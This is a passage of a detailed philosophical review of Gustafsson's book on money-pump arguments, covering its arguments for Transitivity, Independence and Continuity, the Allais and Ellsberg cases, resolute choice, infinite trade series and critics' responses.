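An agent who prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A, can be pumped with a weaker premise about bonuses, namely that adding a bonus to one of two equally good options does not make it worse than the other. Let C+ be C with a bonus so small that the agent still prefers B. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter makes four offers in order: keep A for a small fee, swap A for B, swap A for C+, and swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. At the last offer, the agent might end up with either A or C. Precaution therefore requires them to take C+ at the third offer. Since they prefer B to C+, they would take B at the second, and since they prefer A minus the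 fee to B, they pay at the first. This pump does not work on the coffee drinker, who is indifferent between B and C and so may prefer C+ to B.

Both of the book's main routes also exclude every loop of weak preferences that contains at least one strict preference, and they do so without assuming Completeness. Petersen already set such loops aside in his defence of incomplete preferences, so he can accept this result.

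### Independence

Suppose somebody prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because they do not want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because they might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Adding the same 1/3 chance of getting nothing to both options in the first pair gives the second pair, since a 2/3 chance of a 1/2 chance of $3 million is a 1/3 chance of $3 million. This addition reverses the person's preference, which violates Independence.

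In the Independence Money Pump, the agent starts with a ticket that has a 1/3 chance of winning $3 million. For the ticket to win, an event with probability 2/3 must occur, and then a coin must land heads. The exploiter announces two offers:

1. Pay a small fee to keep the ticket, with no further offers, or refuse.
2. If the agent refused and the event has occurred, swap the ticket for $1 million before the coin toss, or keep it.

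At offer 2 the ticket has a 1/2 chance of winning, and the agent would take the $1 million. Refusing offer 1 therefore amounts to choosing a 2/3 chance of $1 million. The agent prefers the ticket to that, even after paying a small enough fee, so they accept offer 1. They could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers, so whatever happens they are worse off by exactly the fee than if they had done so.

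This argument relies on some of the weakest assumptions in Gustafsson's book. The agent has no further choices after paying, so the argument needs only the modest form of backward induction used for the Upfront Money Pump. It does not assume Completeness, Transitivity or precaution.

Gustafsson's earlier paper, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (2020), uses a simpler case without the opening offer. Before the event, the agent prefers the plan of keeping the ticket to the plan of swapping it, but after the event they prefer to swap. Whichever plan they follow, they act against a preference at some point. This version needs no fee, but it assumes outright that no rational agent follows a plan if, now or at any later point they could reach, they prefer the prospect of another available plan.

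### From the weak version to the strong one

These arguments establish only a weak version of Independence. If an agent prefers X to Y, adding the same chance of Z to both must not reverse the preference. This version still allows the preference to become indifference, which the version needed for Expected Utility Theory rules out.

Gustafsson proves that the weak version of Independence cannot replace the strong one among the axioms. His counterexample, which he calls Cancelling Utility Theory and admits is implausible, divides final outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. The value of a prospect is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. This theory satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and the weak version of Independence. It violates the strong version because it ranks a good outcome above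 a neutral one, but gives both prospects a value of zero if each outcome has a 1/2 chance of being replaced by a cancelling one.

The argument for the strong version uses Completeness to exclude a preferential gap between the two mixtures. That leaves an agent who prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures of A and B with C. Gustafsson turns this into a reversal in three steps:

- Some souring A− is still preferable to B.
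- Replacing A with A− in the mixture makes the mixture worse. This is a stochastic dominance principle.
- By Transitivity, the agent therefore prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A− and C.

The agent now prefers A− to B, but reverses that preference when the same chance of C is added to both. They will therefore pay in the Independence Money Pump.

The dominance principle used here is a special case of the strong version of Independence, in which one of the two prospects is a souring of the other. Although this resembles the fault in the bonus argument for Transitivity, critics of Independence generally accept this special case. Lara Buchak, for instance, defends some well-known violations of Independence but accepts a stronger dominance principle.

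### Allais and Ellsberg

Buchak defends the preferences in a problem that Maurice Allais published in 1953:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Ticket 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Ticket 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Ticket 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2 and ticket 4 to ticket 3. The tickets in each pair differ only in the first two columns, which are the same for both pairs. The preferences therefore conflict with the idea that a shared part of two gambles should not affect which one is preferred. They do not by themselves violate the version of Independence needed for Expected Utility Theory, because they do not determine how the agent ranks $1 million against a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

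Gustafsson therefore has a separate pump for them. The agent will receive ticket 3 if a coin lands heads and ticket 2 if it lands tails. They can pay a small fee to keep this arrangement, with no further offers. If they refuse, then after the toss they can pay twice the fee to swap ticket 3 for ticket 4, or ticket 2 for ticket 1, and they would swap either way. But before the toss, the original arrangement and the swapped one both give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Refusing would give the agent the same chances for twice the fee, so they pay the single fee, although they could have kept the original arrangement for free.

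The argument requires the agent to match equally likely outcomes across different events, as the pump with chance events against cyclic preferences also did. If they instead compared the arrangements event by event, they would prefer swapping, which improves their ticket whether the coin lands heads or tails. Someone with Allais preferences must reject one of these two methods of comparison. Buchak's dominance principle supports matching, so a defender of Allais preferences who follows her has a reason to reject the event-by-event principle, and therefore the book's dominance argument for Transitivity, which relies on it. Gustafsson can reply without circularity, because his pump against Allais preferences does not assume Transitivity.

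In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In both cases they prefer the bet with a known chance, a preference called ambiguity aversion. Gustafsson applies the same pump to people with these preferences, treating the chance of drawing red or black as an unknown probability. But on many theories of ambiguity aversion, ordinary probabilities cannot represent such an agent's uncertainty.

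### Paying to avoid information

Elga and Gustafsson avoid this difficulty by stating their assumptions in terms of preferences between bets, without assigning probabilities. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and remain so as the agent learns more, and that the agent does not change their mind about the final outcomes. Under a further assumption, Learning Elimination, an agent who has learned something compares bets only by what the bets pay in the remaining possibilities. They also assume that any souring makes a bet worse, and that a small enough souring does not reverse a preference.

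Suppose the agent would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on drawing red from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion, and would also rather bet on tails than on black. Suppose too that they are about to learn whether the results match, meaning heads with red or tails with black.

If the results match, the bets on heads and red pay the same, as do the bets on tails and black, so the agent becomes indifferent within each pair. Their original preferences for heads over red and for tails over black both disappear. If the results do not match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on black, and a bet on tails pays the same as a bet on red. If the agent would then prefer red to heads, their preference for heads over red would reverse. Otherwise they would find heads at least as preferable as red, and therefore black at least as preferable as tails, so their preference for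 tails over black would disappear or reverse. The agent can therefore foresee losing a particular preference whichever answer they get.

The exploiter uses whichever preference is affected. Suppose it is the preference for heads over red, and the agent holds a bet on heads with a small charge attached. They can pay a further fee to keep the bet and receive no more offers. If they refuse, they learn whether the results match and can then swap their bet for a free bet on red. Whatever they learn, they would swap, because red is then at least as good as heads and carries no charge. But before they learn this, they prefer heads to red even with both the charge and the fee. So they pay the fee, although they could have kept their bet without it.

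As in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent has no further choices after paying, so the proof doesn't need the strong form of backward induction that Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 result required. Elga and Gustafsson also give a variant that works on myopic and naive agents.

Elga and Gustafsson conclude only that ambiguity aversion is irrational if vulnerability to a money pump is a mark of irrationality, and they do not answer the general objections to that assumption. They also exclude agents who use ambiguity only to break exact ties and would pay nothing to avoid it. Such agents can behave just like expected utility maximisers.

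### Continuity

Suppose somebody prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. This violates Continuity, which requires them to accept the risk if it is small enough.

Given the other axioms, an agent can violate Continuity in only two ways. The candy-bar agent treats every chance of the worst outcome as too high. An agent of the opposite kind would give up a modest good for any chance of the best outcome, however small.

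Gustafsson has a pump for each. Suppose the candy-bar agent starts with two bars and a tiny risk of sudden death. They prefer one bar to two bars with any risk of death, but they also prefer two bars minus some small fee, perhaps ten cents, to one bar for free. By Transitivity, they will pay that fee to remove the risk, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so the fee stays fixed while the benefit shrinks towards nothing. In the other pump, the agent pays a fixed sum for any chance of the best outcome, however tiny.

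Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". The agent gets a slightly better chance of a good outcome for their money, so they do not violate the Principle of Unexploitability. He therefore relies on the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, according to which it is irrational to follow a plan that costs a fixed amount and is arbitrarily likely to leave one with just what one could have kept for free. He admits that this principle may be less plausible than the original.

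No ordinary money pump could support Continuity. Gustafsson describes a theory called Stochastic Leximin, which compares prospects by the probability of the worst outcomes and considers better outcomes only to break ties. If the agent's ranking of final outcomes is complete and transitive, the theory satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. It violates Continuity, yet no exploiter can lead its followers into a sure loss.

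An agent who considers death infinitely worse than missing a candy bar could call it sensible to pay a fixed sum to reduce the risk. Gustafsson replies that such an agent should pay any finite sum for an arbitrarily small reduction, which seems fanatical. But he concedes that an infinite difference may justify this, and he finds the argument compelling only for agents who have no rationally permissible infinite differences in their preferences. This leaves the hardest case open, since people may refuse every risk of death for a candy bar because they think the difference is infinite.

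## Resolute choice, infinite series of trades, and the book's reception

Gustafsson's arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence all rely on Decision-Tree Separability, which defenders of resolute choice reject. They think an agent who has adopted a plan should follow it, even where the agent would choose otherwise without the plan.

In the Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker with cyclic preferences could plan at the start to refuse every offer. They would refuse to pay for A, refuse B, and keep A at the last offer although they prefer C. They would end with their original cup and pay nothing. But an agent with the same preferences who faced only the last offer would take C. If keeping A is rational for the planner, the reason must lie in a part of the decision tree that they have already left.

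Giving up separability also makes decision problems harder to solve, because backward induction no longer works if the right final choice depends on what came before. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) interprets resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves and proposes ways to implement it that avoid money pumps and remain practical to compute.

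Gustafsson thinks resolute choice looks plausible only until somebody spells out how it works. He distinguishes six versions. The Conservative Approach lets agents deviate whenever they prefer to, so it does not help in the Upfront Money Pump. The other five would keep the exploiter from getting paid.

### Overriding, revising or removing a preference

In the simplest version of resolute choice, the agent prefers C at the last offer, all things considered, but keeps A anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the descriptions of the outcomes already cover everything the agent cares about, so nothing else could count in favour of A.

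David Gauthier defends following the plan on the grounds that it leaves the agent with A. Without the plan, they would have paid and ended up with A−, which is worse. Gustafsson, following Michael Bratman, replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that it no longer applies at the last offer. The alternative to A is then C, which the agent prefers to A.

Edward McClennen, the best-known defender of resolute choice, suggested that agents who adopt a plan change their preferences to fit it. The drinker would then prefer A to everything else on offer and feel no temptation. Gustafsson welcomes this suggestion and writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If people have to give up their cyclic preferences to escape a money pump, something was wrong with those preferences. For the same reason, he is not troubled by evidence that real people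 do not let an exploiter pump them indefinitely.

In a third version, the agent loses the ability to deviate from the plan once they adopt it. Gustafsson finds this account of ability implausible, since people can usually still break a plan they have made. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, but sailing past them tied up was a different option from sailing past them untied.

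This leads to an objection to the second and third versions. Changing one's preferences or tying one's hands is an extra option that the original decision tree did not include. If we add it to the tree with a high enough cost, the agent prefers the other options and is back in the original pump. The objection does not assume separability, but it does need the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, because people can often change their minds for free. Given that principle, the costly case only has to be possible.

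### Putting the past into the outcome

McClennen also suggested that the drinker might still prefer C to A but have a second-order preference for steadfastness that outweighs that preference. Gustafsson replies that the axioms apply to an agent's overall preferences, which should already include any wish to honour commitments.

Defenders can include that wish by describing the outcomes more finely. At the last offer, the drinker then chooses between "A, having stuck to the plan" and "C, having abandoned it". They can prefer the first even though they would take C over A if they had made no plan. Mark Machina and McClennen developed versions of this idea. The agent never acts against a preference, and does not even violate separability, because each remaining option now includes its history. The pumps may also become impossible, since an outcome that includes facts about the rest of a tree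 cannot occur in a different tree. Some critics of the Independence argument similarly say that their preferences were always about whole courses of action.

If there were no limit on such descriptions, no behaviour could violate an axiom. Someone who seemed to choose in a circle could always say that the A they gave up differed slightly from the A they bought back. Gustafsson therefore adopts the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which treats two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

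John Broome proposed distinguishing outcomes if and only if it is rational to have a preference between them. Gustafsson changed this to allow for outcomes so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap, in which case no preference between them would be rational even though they are plainly different.

An example from Broome illustrates the principle. Someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. The apparent cycle disappears if staying at home to avoid the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home to avoid Rome.

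Suppose they also prefer mountaineering to staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. Their preferences are then cyclic even on the finer description, but no exploiter can take advantage of this, because nobody could choose between these two options. If mountaineering were available, Rome would not be the only alternative to staying at home.

Gustafsson replies that this person may rationally care about cowardice, but not about which alternative they turned down. "Staying at home when the only alternative is Rome" is therefore the same outcome as "staying at home without being a coward". He asserts that somebody could face a choice between this outcome and mountaineering, so a money pump is possible. He gives no example of such a choice, though one can imagine a case where staying at home takes as much courage as climbing.

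### Sunk costs

Gustafsson argues that the drinker should not care about the plan for its own sake either. By the last offer, their reasons for adopting it no longer matter, and merely having decided on it gives them no reason to stick to it. Even when they made the plan, they preferred C to A, leaving the plan itself aside.

McClennen's drinker might instead care about not being money-pumped. At the last offer in the standard money pump, the drinker holds B and can pay to get A back, ending up with A−. They otherwise prefer A− to B, but they might refuse because accepting would complete the pump. Gustafsson replies that the free A is by then a sunk cost, so the drinker has no reason to care that they could once have had it. He does not conclude that there is nothing wrong with being pumped, since it is irrational to pay for what one could keep for free. But paying need not be irrational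 once the free option is gone.

The Upfront Money Pump makes this harder to argue, because the agent pays at the first offer, before any cost is sunk. Gustafsson answers by working backwards. Once the agent has refused to pay, nobody can pump them any more, so a dislike of being pumped has no effect on their later choices. They would take C at the last offer, and so B at the second. They can foresee at the start that they will not end up with A, and should treat the loss of A as a cost that *will* be sunk.

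This result is rather odd, because the agent must not care at the first offer that they are paying for something they could keep for free, yet Gustafsson uses this same fact to argue that their preferences are irrational. He doesn't contradict himself, since he holds that the preferences are irrational, not the payment. But a critic who thinks A is still available at the first offer could fairly ask why the theorist may take that into account when the agent may not.

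Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction on what people may care about departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would require only that preferences fit together. His arguments therefore depend on judgements about what is worth caring about, and these can be hard to make. In an example from Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than choose. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although the coin could have favoured Benjamin. Her preference seems to depend on a part of the decision tree that she can no longer reach.

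Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. This seems right, but it means some facts about the past can be part of an outcome. Somebody who keeps their resolutions as a matter of integrity could ask why fairness counts as part of an outcome and integrity does not. The principle of individuation does not settle this, because it takes for granted which differences a rational person may care about.

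### The case for planning

McClennen's best defence of resolute choice, as *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains it, is that the agent should be able to defend the plan both when they make it and when they carry it out. Planning coordinates their choices over time, which saves scarce resources that they value at both times. This defence does not treat the past as important in itself. The coffee drinker still values the fee at the last offer, and they have it only because they are someone who follows through on plans.

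Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, describes a more familiar case, in which a person has 30 days to write a paper and a new video game to play. Each day they prefer another day of the game to another day of writing, but they would rather write for all 30 days than play for all 30. If they always follow that daily preference, they never write the paper. It seems sensible to plan to play for ten days and then write.

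According to Williamson, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou would let this person abandon the plan for a given reason only if consistently acting on that kind of reason would still lead to an acceptable result. On day 11, wanting one more day of play fails this test, because the same reason will apply on day 12 and every day after. The person is considering what lies ahead, not sunk costs. The test helps the coffee drinker less at the last offer, where no further choices follow and taking C leads to nothing worse.

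Gustafsson's objections to acting against one's preferences and to caring about sunk costs come close to assuming separability. Both assume that an agent's reasons for choosing can come only from the remaining options and the agent's present preferences between them. Many people with no view about decision trees would agree that it is irrational to choose what one likes less, so the objections are not simply circular. But Gauthier rejects that starting point, because he evaluates whole plans first and single acts only as parts of them.

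One can also accept much of what Gustafsson says here without accepting his conclusion about cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz agreed that an exploiter cannot pump a resolute agent, but argued that rationality does not require resoluteness, because the rationality of an action is a local matter. He still doubted that being exploitable proves anyone irrational.

Some readers have asked in online discussions of the book whether separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. An agent who remembers the earlier offers could refuse any trade that would complete a pump, even if their preferences are cyclic. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson answered a similar proposal about incomplete preferences by saying that his objection does not depend on the agent forgetting earlier offers. The agent may remember turning down a better option, but since that option is no longer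 available, it gives them no reason to rule out a remaining one. He added that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify such a policy, since having complete preferences would also avoid them.

Other participants suggested that money-pump arguments are about agents trying to achieve results in the world, and that somebody who enjoys going round in circles has a preference about the process. This seems to describe that person fairly, but it doesn't apply to the coffee drinker, who takes no pleasure in swapping cups.

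### An infinite series of gains

Another objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much. Suppose an agent has A and prefers more money to less. An exploiter offers them a dollar, then another, and so on without end. Each trade makes the agent better off, and they can stop at any point and keep what they have received. But if they accept every offer, they must give all the money back and pay an extra dollar, which leaves them with A−. If this agent has to accept every trade, even someone with faultless preferences can be exploited.

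Gustafsson argues that rationality cannot require this. Backward induction normally starts from the last choice, and this series has none, but his proof by contradiction doesn't need one. Suppose that rationality requires the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, they can predict that they would accept all the later ones. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leaves them with A. Since they prefer A, accepting is irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

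Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne claimed in 2004 that an agent who cannot bind themselves or influence their later choices must accept every offer. Gustafsson points out that his proof does not assume that the agent can do either.

To show that accepting every offer is not even *permissible*, he needs a stronger premise, which he calls preventative backward induction. Under this premise, an option is irrational if it might rationally lead to an outcome worse than every outcome that some other option might rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permissible, accepting the first offer might rationally lead to A−. Refusing it can lead only to A, so accepting it would be irrational, which is again a contradiction.

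This premise is more demanding than Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, which applies only when the agent does not prefer the other possible result to the bad one. Preventative backward induction can rule out an option because of one bad result that the agent might rationally choose, however good the other possible results are. A reader who doubted Minimal Unidimensional Precaution has more reason to doubt this premise.

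Neither proof establishes when the agent should stop. The agent cannot adopt a rule of always ending the series at the first opportunity, because the exploiter could then open with an offer to go away for a small fee. Gustafsson says he will "merely sketch" an answer. The agent should consider the possible rationales for choosing, discard any that they would not find compelling later if they acted on it, and act on the remaining rationale with the best prospect.

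He thinks this favours walking away with A. The agent has a good reason not to pay for what they can keep for free, but any number of trades they might choose to stop after is arbitrary. If they plan to stop after a googolplex of trades, they will see nothing special about that number when they reach it and will want to go on.

Gustafsson also considers letting chance decide when the agent stops. If the agent refuses each offer with probability p, the probability that they accept the first n offers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so they are practically certain to stop at some point. But they might be tempted to ignore the result and try again. It is also unclear what p should be, since a smaller p always gives a larger expected gain.

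A resolute agent could decide on a million trades, stop there and leave with $1,000,000, while the agent in Gustafsson's sketch leaves with nothing extra. Gustafsson rejects this plan because the agent would no longer care about it when the time came to carry it out, which is the same reason he gives against resolute choice in general. But in this case he cannot blame the agent's preferences for the poor result. This seems to me a better argument for resolute choice than any of the finite money pumps provide.

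Gustafsson mainly answers the infinite case by distinguishing exploitation from forgoing a sure gain. Wherever the agent stops, they could have had another dollar, so they cannot avoid forgoing a sure gain, but they can avoid paying the exploiter. If forgoing a sure gain were a sign of irrationality, faultless preferences would be irrational, so he counts only exploitation. This is also why he does not rely on John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump, which fails as an exploitation scheme. The distinction is enough for his argument, but he says little about why losing a dollar one had should be a worse sign of irrationality than passing up a dollar one could have had.

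### Responses to the book

Published responses have mostly addressed single premises or axioms, and together they do not assess the whole book. Several defend cyclic preferences by giving planning a larger role.

Williamson cites Gustafsson for the claim that cyclic preferences can be rational only if agents can make plans and carry them out. The two can agree about what the money pump shows, but Gustafsson rejects cyclic preferences, while Williamson is sympathetic to them. Williamson holds that rational agents should carry out a plan when they reach the situation they planned for and their beliefs and preferences have not changed.

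In *Disorderly Preferences*, Andreou (2023) defends cyclic and incomplete preferences in similar ways and reinterprets the money-pump argument. She thinks people also sort options into categories such as "terrible", "good" and "great", and that rationality requires them not to end up in a lower category than necessary. In an example by Warren Quinn, a person can repeatedly turn up a device that causes pain, and receives more money each time. They always prefer the next setting to the current one, but they prefer the first setting to the last. Under Andreou's requirement, they must stop before the result is terrible, even though this means acting against a preference.

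For money pumps, she adds that it is irrational to end up with something that is worse than another alternative in one respect and the same in every other. This principle is broader than Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability because it does not mention an exploiter. In the infinite series of trades, it seems to imply that the agent is irrational wherever they stop, since one more trade would have given them the same thing plus an extra dollar. Gustafsson's narrower principle avoids that implication.

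Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, agrees with Andreou that rationality can apply to a whole series of choices, but doubts that this requires categories. The rule that keeps a self-regulating agent from picking A− excludes an option X if the agent prefers some other option both to X and to everything they like less than X. Thoma suggests applying this rule to the whole series. In the standard pump, an agent who holds B must then refuse to pay for A, even though they prefer A− to B.

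Thoma considers this no more problematic than choosing among all the cups at once, when an agent with cyclic preferences must pass over a cup they prefer to the one they pick. But the comparison works only if the agent still takes the free A into account at the last offer. If they consider only B and A−, the rule requires them to take A−. Her proposal therefore offers a principled way to give up separability, but someone who accepts separability has no reason to adopt it.

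She also argues that preferences can misrepresent what people care about. If the fee is a real loss, she thinks ending up with A− is irrational even for somebody who prefers A− to A. Gustafsson's principle does not apply to that person, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in freely losing money if one does not prefer to have more of it.

In 2020, Thoma questioned whether money-pump arguments can combine backward induction with judging an agent by the plans available at the start. Backward induction makes sense if rational agents should pursue whatever they most prefer among the options now open to them, while the second standard makes sense if they should do well by their preferences over the options open at the start. The two conflict at the second offer of the Independence Money Pump, where the agent wants to swap the ticket they initially preferred to keep.

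Gustafsson replies that the argument is meant to reveal this conflict. The two standards never conflict for someone who satisfies Expected Utility Theory, so he concludes that an agent who has to violate one of them is irrational. The conclusion follows if both standards are requirements of rationality. But a resolute agent accepts only the second, and an agent who considers only their present options accepts only the first, so neither has to violate a standard they accept.
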